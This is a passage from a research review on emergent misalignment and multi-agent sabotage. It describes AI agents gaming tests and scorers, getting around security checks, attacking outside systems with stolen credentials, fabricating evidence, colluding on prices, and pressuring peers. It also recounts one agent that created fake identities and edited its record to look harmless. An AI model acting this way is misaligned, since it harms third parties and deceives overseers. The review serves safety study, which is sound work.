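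Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that bad advice has the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. They gave each model 44 general prompts and measured how often the answers showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not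 become misaligned.

The wrong answers in these datasets came from a language model prompted to write them, so fine-tuning might only copy a prompted model's character into another model's weights. Trained and prompted models would then be alike because of how the datasets were made. Wang and colleagues addressed this with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and it also became misaligned. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they suggest that the training draws on something the model already contains.

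Ordinary human writing seems less likely to cause emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on a selection of human-written documents did not reliably produce it, while fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. Laboratory experiments may therefore exaggerate how easily a developer could create a misaligned model by accident.

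### What training changes inside the model

To find out what the bad advice had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had increased. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became misaligned, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

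The most influential of the ten corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every emergently misaligned model examined.

Vetter and colleagues found a similar pattern in four open-weight models, where fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, the characters that some jailbreak prompts tell a model to play. Some of the o3-mini models rewarded for bad answers mentioned such characters in their reasoning, including "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"). These findings are the best reason to think that a prompted adversary can stand in for a trained one, since both may depend on characters that the model learned from its original training text. In related work, *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies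 directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits.

But shared features don't guarantee similar behavior. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the training damages the model's normal character more than it installs a coherent evil one. They asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave many different answers, often without naming their real developer. The models' ability to recognize their own writing also fell to about chance in nearly every case.

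Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked fine-tuned models to play characters and fill in questionnaires. Across four model families, harmful fine-tuning made the answers more extreme, and less consistent when the same character got the same question again. A model in this state might make a poor undercover saboteur because it would have trouble keeping up any role, including that of an honest teammate.

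### Misalignment from ordinary training goals

Reward hacking can lead a model to behave harmfully even if it was never trained on deliberately bad answers. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by making a test pass without fixing the bug. Wang and colleagues report that a model that learned to reward hack on real coding tasks became more prone to deception and to sabotaging oversight, though not broadly misaligned. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic also reported misalignment arising from reward hacking, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious parties.

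Tagade and colleagues reused two of the Anthropic tests. One measures whether a model would disrupt the systems that monitor it, and the other whether it would frame a human colleague to gain more control over a company's resources. GPT-4.1 did worse on both after being fine-tuned only on unpopular artistic tastes. Its average misalignment score on these and two other tests rose from 0.03 to 0.49. The model had no tools to carry out its plans, so the tests measured willingness rather than successful sabotage.

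Rewarding persuasion can have a similar effect on how a model treats other agents. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train models, rewarding them only for changing what a receiver believed. The models fabricated evidence more than four times as often per game as before this training, and the number of different misaligned strategies they used per game rose by more than 25 percent. A developer might want a persuasive sales or negotiating agent, so this is a more realistic way to end up with a dishonest teammate than fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

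### How a trained agent differs from a prompted saboteur

Models misaligned by training do harm much less consistently than prompted adversaries. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), one set of models with a trained Hitler persona gave misaligned answers to general questions only 11 percent of the time. If an engineer in McAllister and colleagues' pipeline planted bugs at that rate, it would sabotage about 18 of the 164 problems and could lower the team's score by at most 11 points, compared with the 53.7 points that the largest Qwen team lost. At the same rate, the chance of at least one planted bug in 20 independent tasks would still be about 90 percent. The real rate on coding tasks could be very different, since the 11 percent comes from questions chosen to bring out misalignment.

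*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment usually transfers best to the kind of task used in training, and that changing the subject matters less. For example, a model trained on harmful tutoring was more misaligned when tutoring, even in new subjects, than a model trained on harmful critiques. The same model might therefore do damage as a team's engineer but behave well as its reviewer, and an experiment that tested it in only one role could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

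An agent made misaligned by training has no malicious instruction in its prompt for an operator to delete. Adding good instructions isn't a reliable fix, because the misalignment rate in *Conditional misalignment* varied between 3 and 19 percent under different system prompts, with no clear pattern. Retraining worked much better for Wang and colleagues, who used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

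*Conditional misalignment* warns that common remedies can hide misalignment until a prompt resembles the original training data. Tagade and colleagues found that a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code described itself normally until they asked it to answer in the form of a Python string. A team of agents writing software would produce that kind of trigger constantly.

A teammate may not be able to detect a misaligned agent by asking it about itself. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes models that often produce harmful answers but call themselves aligned and reject those same answers when asked to judge them. The finding is also mildly encouraging for code review, because a reviewer running on the same misaligned model might still reject the engineer's harmful work. Other models in the study behaved as they described themselves, and the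 difference depended on the subject of the fine-tuning data.

A prompted role can break down under training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a debater that was told to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but as training went on it ignored the instructions and solved the problems correctly. This shows that a malicious instruction can leave a model's underlying habits intact. It isn't evidence that a prompted adversary would give up during an ordinary sabotage experiment, because agents aren't retrained partway through those.

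### Putting a trained bad member in a team

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. In its hypothetical scenario, a chat platform gives every agent a harmless prompt, so an attacker can only tamper with an agent's weights before it joins. The researchers first trained one agent to support its claims with persuasive evidence, then edited a small part of the model to replace a true fact with a false one.

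The false facts spread increasingly to the honest agents as the conversation went on. They could also persist after the conversation ended if honest agents stored the chat and looked it up later. The altered agent kept its general abilities, so an ordinary performance test wouldn't have exposed it.

This agent had neither a malicious instruction nor a harmful aim. It repeated a claim that its altered weights made it treat as true. Teammates could correct it with reliable evidence, whereas evidence alone might not stop an agent that wanted to mislead them. The experiment is therefore a good model of a tampered checkpoint but a weak model of a scheming agent. The three models it used, Vicuna, LLaMA 3 and Gemma, are also very old now.

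More recent experiments use attackers trained to attack. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained attacker with a prompted one on the same task. Three honest GPT-4o agents, given different mixtures of stubborn, suggestible and neutral personalities, start at random points on a line and have ten rounds to agree on a place to meet. They agreed in 95 percent of runs with no attacker, 86 percent with a prompted attacker and 83 percent with a trained one.

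Sun and colleagues conclude that training makes the attacker stronger, but they call the results preliminary, and the evidence is thin. The gap between the two attackers is 13 runs out of 500, and each did more damage than the other in five of the ten mixtures of personalities. The trained attacker was also a small program, not a misaligned language model. It chose a position and inserted it into a ready-made message, so it could not argue for that position as the prompted attacker could.

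*Persuasion from Within* (2026) applies this approach to debates over multiple-choice questions. The attacker gets a reward of +1 if most honest agents finish on a chosen wrong answer, −1 if most finish on the right one, and 0 otherwise. Pan and colleagues used a similar idea, training attackers and defenders together. In all three cases the researchers wrote the harmful goal into the reward instead of the prompt. These attackers may be better than prompted ones at winning, but they still pursue a goal that somebody chose for them, and they pursue it all the time.

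The label on an experiment can hide this: Heo and colleagues call the prompted saboteurs in their kitchen "misaligned members".

### Misconduct with no assigned villain

An agent's situation can also lead it to misbehave. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several agents run competing vending-machine businesses for a year. The agents are instructed to run a profitable business, and the researchers found no mention of deception or collusion in the instructions they could check.

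The study classed 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned because they contained threats, manipulation, price-fixing or false claims. All 20 simulations produced such emails. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to a competitor under the name Charlie Downs and proposed that they both charge $3.00 for water.

About 65 percent of the misaligned emails were false factual claims, many of which could be mistakes. Without the false claims, the rate of misaligned emails would be about 4.4 percent. Li and colleagues also checked summaries of the agents' reasoning, which were available for 218 of the flagged emails. The summaries confirmed a bad intention in 33 of these, none of which was a false factual claim. But the summaries may leave things out. They also showed that agents had knowingly misrepresented something in another 69 emails that had looked innocent.

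Carelessness and deceit are hard to tell apart here. The agents made 137 false claims about payments. They could have checked every one against their bank records, and in 73 percent of cases the agent had looked at those records within the previous simulated day.

The misconduct was also widespread. In 59 of the 79 cases in which a model ran a business in a simulation, it sent at least one misaligned email. The standard experiment places one saboteur among honest colleagues, so it is a poor model of this behavior. A defense that finds and removes the worst agent would probably leave much of the problem unsolved. These agents were competitors, though, and might behave better if they shared a goal.

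A shared goal doesn't prevent the problem entirely. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same jobs, including building a news recommender. Single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on a language model in 37 of 50, almost always without explicit safeguards. The paper attributes such failures partly to a manager that drops ethical constraints when it divides up the work. Similarly, in Ding and colleagues' test, Sonnet couldn't see the danger from the subtasks GPT-5 gave it.

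### Does misalignment spread between agents?

In the vending simulation, if an agent had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor, the odds that its next email to that competitor would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high. That would raise a 12 percent chance to about 18 percent. Li and colleagues treat this only as an association, since something else in the relationship could have caused both emails.

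*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea more directly. Three agents play five rounds of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, talking before each decision. Before and after the game, an agent with a neutral prompt answers yes-or-no questions about its character. In some games, all three players have that neutral prompt. In others, one opponent has instructions to be cooperative and honest, and the other to win by any means, including lying.

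The table shows how the neutral agent's score for Machiavellianism changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Three neutral players | With one malicious and one benevolent opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 (not significant) | +36 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 |

The contagion effect is large for two models and absent for the others, so it isn't a general property of language models. The scores come from questionnaires, and an agent that agrees with ruthless statements after a ruthless game may not sabotage its next task.

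Repeating the neutral agent's system prompt during the game made the drift worse in DeepSeek and Llama. Chang and colleagues think this is because the prompt leaves out traits, such as agreeableness, that the model has by default. A simpler explanation is that the prompt begins by calling the agent "a competitive game player", so repeating it encourages competition. Adding statements that reflected the model's original traits removed most of the drift.

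Other experiments also start the spread with a prompted agent. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, gave one agent a belief and a drive to pass it on. They found that harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones and that a short warning stopped nearly all of the spread. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, found that an agent could pass a harmful goal to a later, well-behaved agent through stored notes. This happened in 58 percent of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal and in 18 percent when the prompt described only its values. The difference suggests that experiments with explicit malicious goals may overstate how readily a misaligned agent would recruit others.

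*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that examples in a model's context can cause emergent misalignment without fine-tuning, and that the effect depends on whether the context invites the model to continue in the same way. A teammate's harmful messages might therefore have less effect on an agent when they arrive as reports from someone else than when they look like the agent's own earlier replies.

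Misalignment can also spread through training, though more slowly. When Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a misaligned model's descriptions of itself, the misalignment carried over at least as strongly as if they had used the original harmful data. A company that trained new agents on old agents' logs could spread misalignment this way, although the result comes from one model and one dataset.

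### The missing comparison

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that puts a prompted adversary and an emergently misaligned model in the same team on the same task. The search was limited, so one may exist. Sun and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but its trained attacker is a program built to disrupt agreement.

This gap matters because nobody can work out from tests of single models whether a trained agent would harm a team more or less than a prompted one. The trained agent seems to do harm less often, but it might be harder to catch, because occasional harm mixed with good work looks more like ordinary error.

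McAllister and colleagues' pipeline would be an easy place to start. One version of the engineer would have the usual malicious profile, and another would have an ordinary profile but run on a copy of the model fine-tuned on subtly wrong code. A third, also with an ordinary profile but fine-tuned on correct code, would show how much of any drop in the HumanEval score comes from fine-tuning itself. Insecure code would be poor training data here, because code with a security hole can pass every HumanEval test, so the measured drop might be zero.

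The researchers would then compare only the problems where the engineer planted a bug, and count how often the reviewer and the Fixer corrected it. If the repair rates matched, the strong results for repair would probably extend to agents that training has made harmful, even if such agents sabotage far fewer tasks. The researchers could also run the reviewer on the fine-tuned model to test whether a misaligned reviewer still rejects misaligned work.

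## Uninstructed misconduct by agents in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents under test at two organizations attacked outside systems without being told to. Both events show how agents misbehave in groups when no researcher has prompted them to, though neither was a controlled experiment.

### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on August 26, describe the larger incident. METR is a research organization that tests AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

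The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of text called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. An unreleased research model powered about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

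Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on a server that all the agents used to install software. Other agents found it and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer, the program that marked their answers, would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check. According to METR, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, but they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected.

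As part of that search, they turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for clues about the scorer. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials on the internet and shared them. The attack began the next day, and about 700 agents took part before Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

### What the agents wanted

METR used a language model to classify the motives, sometimes several per agent, that 100 agents stated in their reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30.

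METR concludes that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scorer rather than steal the answers, though its researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers, but it also describes how beliefs about the scorer kept agents working on Hugging Face after they had the correct flag. The two accounts overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and evidence of how the scorer had treated it. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, and the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect.

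Some agents also gave up their own chances of success to help the group. An agent had to risk failing its own task to learn more about the scorer or about what happened when a target program crashed. One coordinating agent assigned others to recruit volunteers, mainly agents with little of their computing budget left. When one volunteer tried to delay by two hours, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer had already spoiled its own chances by seeing the flag, whereas the experiment could "save hundreds". The volunteer appears to have given in.

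Many volunteers believed they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose by this apparent altruism. OpenAI had also trained the models to work with other agents on some tasks, and it thinks the unauthorized communication grew out of that training. Its monitoring found more of this communication as one of the research model's training runs went on. Attempts to probe the test environment, a form of reward hacking, also became more common during that run.

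### Coordination and dissent

The agents divided up the work and invented rules for it. An agent could post HOLD to make others wait or VETO to block a plan. The main coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments posted on the board while it was active. METR randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work from the coordinator, either directly or through another agent. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began publishing cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message.

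The rules worked only some of the time. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none of them answered. Another complained on the board that a fellow agent kept ignoring its requests to pause.

Agents often recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". This recognition rarely changed what they did. METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access).

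The veto is the clearest case of a teammate's objection stopping something, and it came from an agent whose discoveries had made the attack possible. But no agent vetoed the attack itself. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one.

Dissent may have been more common than this, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did most of the reading for METR. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised malicious code as routine diagnostics, and the reviewing model's summary did not make the deception clear. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated its seriousness, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the plan. This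 is only one example, but it supports the worry that a reviewer running on the same model as a saboteur might excuse the sabotage.

### Reproducing the behavior with other models

In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) tested whether publicly available models would behave the same way. They divided the incident into four steps: writing unauthorized files to a shared server, asking other agents for help, sharing solutions and security flaws, and using those flaws to reach outside systems. For each step, they built a small simulated environment with an impossible task and no instruction to cheat, and ran it 64 times. They tested nine models, but safety filters kept two of them out of the results for the last two steps.

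Almost every run included an attempt to cheat. In one task, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 had to fill in blood test results from online files that it couldn't reach. In all 64 runs, it tried to trick the software server into fetching them, and in seven it left stray files behind. It expressed doubts about hacking in only two runs and went ahead in both, but in 47 runs it expressed concern that making up the missing results would be wrong. It seems to have treated inventing data as much more serious than breaking into a server.

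Asking other agents for help was much rarer. When Slocum and colleagues added one line to the system prompt, telling the model that it had been trained to collaborate with other agents when that helped with a task, the models asked for help far more often. The researchers present the added line as a crude imitation of the collaborative training that OpenAI's model had received.

Models also differed in how often they reasoned about the other agents. In the third step, GLM 5.2 did so in 2 percent of runs and GLM 5.3 in 92 percent. GLM 5.3 often went on to share what it had found.

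### What the reproduction can show about the original agents

The reproduction shows that an impossible task and a weakly protected server are enough to make several current models try to cheat, so the behavior doesn't depend on anything specific to OpenAI's research model. It provides much less evidence about why the original agents acted as they did.

A model that reads the added line may ask for help because collaborative training makes such requests natural, or because the line sounds like permission. The original agents had no such line, so any effect of collaboration on them had to come from training or from the messages they found. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one copy of a model on collaborative tasks and another on solitary ones, then give both the same prompt. They could also keep the added line but state that each agent must work alone. Testing the original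 model would be better, but OpenAI has deactivated it, and METR could not query it either.

Slocum and colleagues also simulated the other agents, using a program that wrote notes to the server. They don't know what notes the original agents saw, and they found that requests for help depended strongly on the notes. Their simple environments may also have raised the rate of cheating, because a model with few tools has little else to try.

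Scale could make the reproduction misleading in the other direction. Suppose one agent in a thousand would post a request for help, independently of the others. The chance of this happening at least once in 64 runs would be only 6 percent, but among 10,000 agents at least one would almost certainly do it. The Hugging Face incident needed only one agent to start a message board that others could find. A rate measured on single agents is therefore a poor guide to how likely a large group is to start cooperating.

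Slocum and colleagues also had a language model design test scenarios from short descriptions of the four behaviors, and its scenarios elicited all four. This method is useful for discovering what a model can be led to do, but the success rate depends on how well the designing model chose its scenarios, so it doesn't measure how often the behaviors would occur in ordinary work.

### Did the agents know they were being tested?

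The agents at OpenAI knew that ExploitGym was a test. The agents in the reproduction often suspected that they were being tested too. Most often they thought the test checked whether they would invent data when a task was impossible. Less often they thought it measured their skill or creativity, and only rarely their alignment.

These suspicions could increase or reduce cheating. A model may try harder to get around the obstacles if it thinks its skill is being tested, as GLM 5.2 did in one transcript, or behave better than usual if it suspects an alignment test. Slocum and colleagues doubt that awareness of being tested explains the near-universal cheating, but they report no comparison in which the same models had no reason to suspect a test.

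In some runs of the second step, the models read the test's source code and saw how it scored them. They concluded, correctly or not, that posting a request for help would raise their score, so they posted one. The researchers excluded these runs. Such runs don't show uninstructed misconduct, because the models took the scoring code to be their instructions.

An agent can also know that a task is a test and still believe that some of the systems involved are real. The agent that wrote that its user had not authorized access to Hugging Face knew it was in a benchmark, but it treated Hugging Face as a real third party. The incident therefore wasn't a harmless game just because the agents knew they were being tested, though it remains unclear whether the same agents would attack anyone during ordinary work.

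### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behavior in its own tests that month. Its *Incident Report* covers seven models and 122 runs of exercises in which an agent attacks a simulated computer network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 percent), while the other five models had no such cases in 44 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes, but the reviewer refused the code.

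AISI didn't make any agent malicious, so it could count how often one went beyond its task. The standard sabotage experiment can't produce a figure like 10 out of 122, because it starts with a malicious agent already in place.

But the count applies only to the conditions of the test, so nobody could use the 8 percent average to estimate how often an office assistant would attack a stranger. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters, and not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt can't explain all the misconduct, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

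Even if the runs were independent, their small number would leave a wide margin of error, from about 5 to 14 percent. They weren't fully independent, since one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained effort. It can't say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

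The rate is also likely to change with each new model. On September 28, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. On October 1, AISI described changes to the security of its evaluations, which may give agents fewer opportunities to misbehave in later tests.

### How the events differ from the usual experiment

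| | Usual sabotage experiment | Hugging Face incident | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt orders the agent to do harm | The prompt limited agents to one flaw in one program | The prompt set a hacking challenge |
| Motive | To spoil the team's work | To pass the test and help other agents | To complete the challenge |
| Number of bad members | One | About 700 | Agents in 10 of 122 runs |
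| Consistency | Malicious from the first message in every run | Built up over days, then became nearly universal | Occasional, and mostly one model |
| Openness with teammates | Hides its aim from them | Shared its plans with them | Left instructions for other agents |

The difference in instruction is less sharp than the table suggests. All these agents had orders to hack something, so they started closer to the misconduct than an agent writing a report would. Those at OpenAI also received requests from each other, and 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample joined partly because of a direct assignment. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent paused because it thought it should not harm an outside system, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent that gives in to such a message resembles a hijacked one, except that no outsider wrote the message.

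Measuring the drop in performance can miss this kind of misconduct, because these agents were trying to raise their scores. If their methods had worked, performance would have risen, and the group would have looked more capable while it attacked another company. An experiment meant to cover such misconduct has to record what agents do to outsiders as well as how well they do the task.

How consistently the agents misbehaved depended on the situation much more than it does for a prompted saboteur. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198 (out of 898) that none of its models had ever solved. A team of agents might therefore work honestly for months and then misbehave on most of its tasks in a week when the tasks were impossible, so its average rate of misconduct would not describe either period.

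The openness is encouraging for monitoring. The agents at OpenAI announced their aims on the board, where a human reader would have found plans and stolen credentials, whereas Xie and colleagues' covert saboteurs were hard to detect because they disguised their aims in ordinary discussion. The agents at OpenAI did try to deceive the scorer. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified in small tests of ways to fool it. Agents also worked around automated security checks, but they rarely seemed concerned about hiding from people. They might have been more guarded if they had expected a human to read the board.

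### One saboteur among loyal agents

The Hugging Face incident nearly reversed the usual arrangement of one bad member among loyal ones. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. Voting would not have helped, because the attackers were the majority. Under Lamport and colleagues' result, a group of 533 can tolerate at most 177 traitors.

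These agents were loyal to each other, so calling them traitors is misleading. They shared discoveries, kept most of their promises and sometimes gave up their own tasks for the group. But they disregarded the limits that OpenAI had set. In the usual experiment, loyalty to the team and loyalty to its operator are the same thing, so the results can't show what happens when the two conflict.

Removing the worst agent probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the cause lay in the models and their tasks more than in any one agent. The agent that started the main message board didn't know about another board that was already in use five hours earlier. OpenAI also unintentionally tested a similar removal in early July, when it rebuilt the shared server after agents had caused an outage and erased an older message board in the process. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and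 by the next day agents had built a new board by a different method.

Some agents still mattered much more than others. One found the credentials and later the first way into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds then switched to the attack. Stopping that agent might have delayed the attack or sent the group elsewhere. Researchers could study such effects by giving every agent an honest prompt and an impossible task, then varying how many of its teammates were already cheating. If one cheating teammate were enough to make most of the others cheat, it would be unsafe to assume a loyal majority for that model.

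AISI's most serious case fits the usual design much better. A single Mythos 5 agent tried to add harmful code to a project run by honest people, and a careful reviewer stopped it, much as the reviewer and the Fixer stopped most sabotage in McAllister and colleagues' experiment. But when someone publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, options that the engineer in that experiment did not have.
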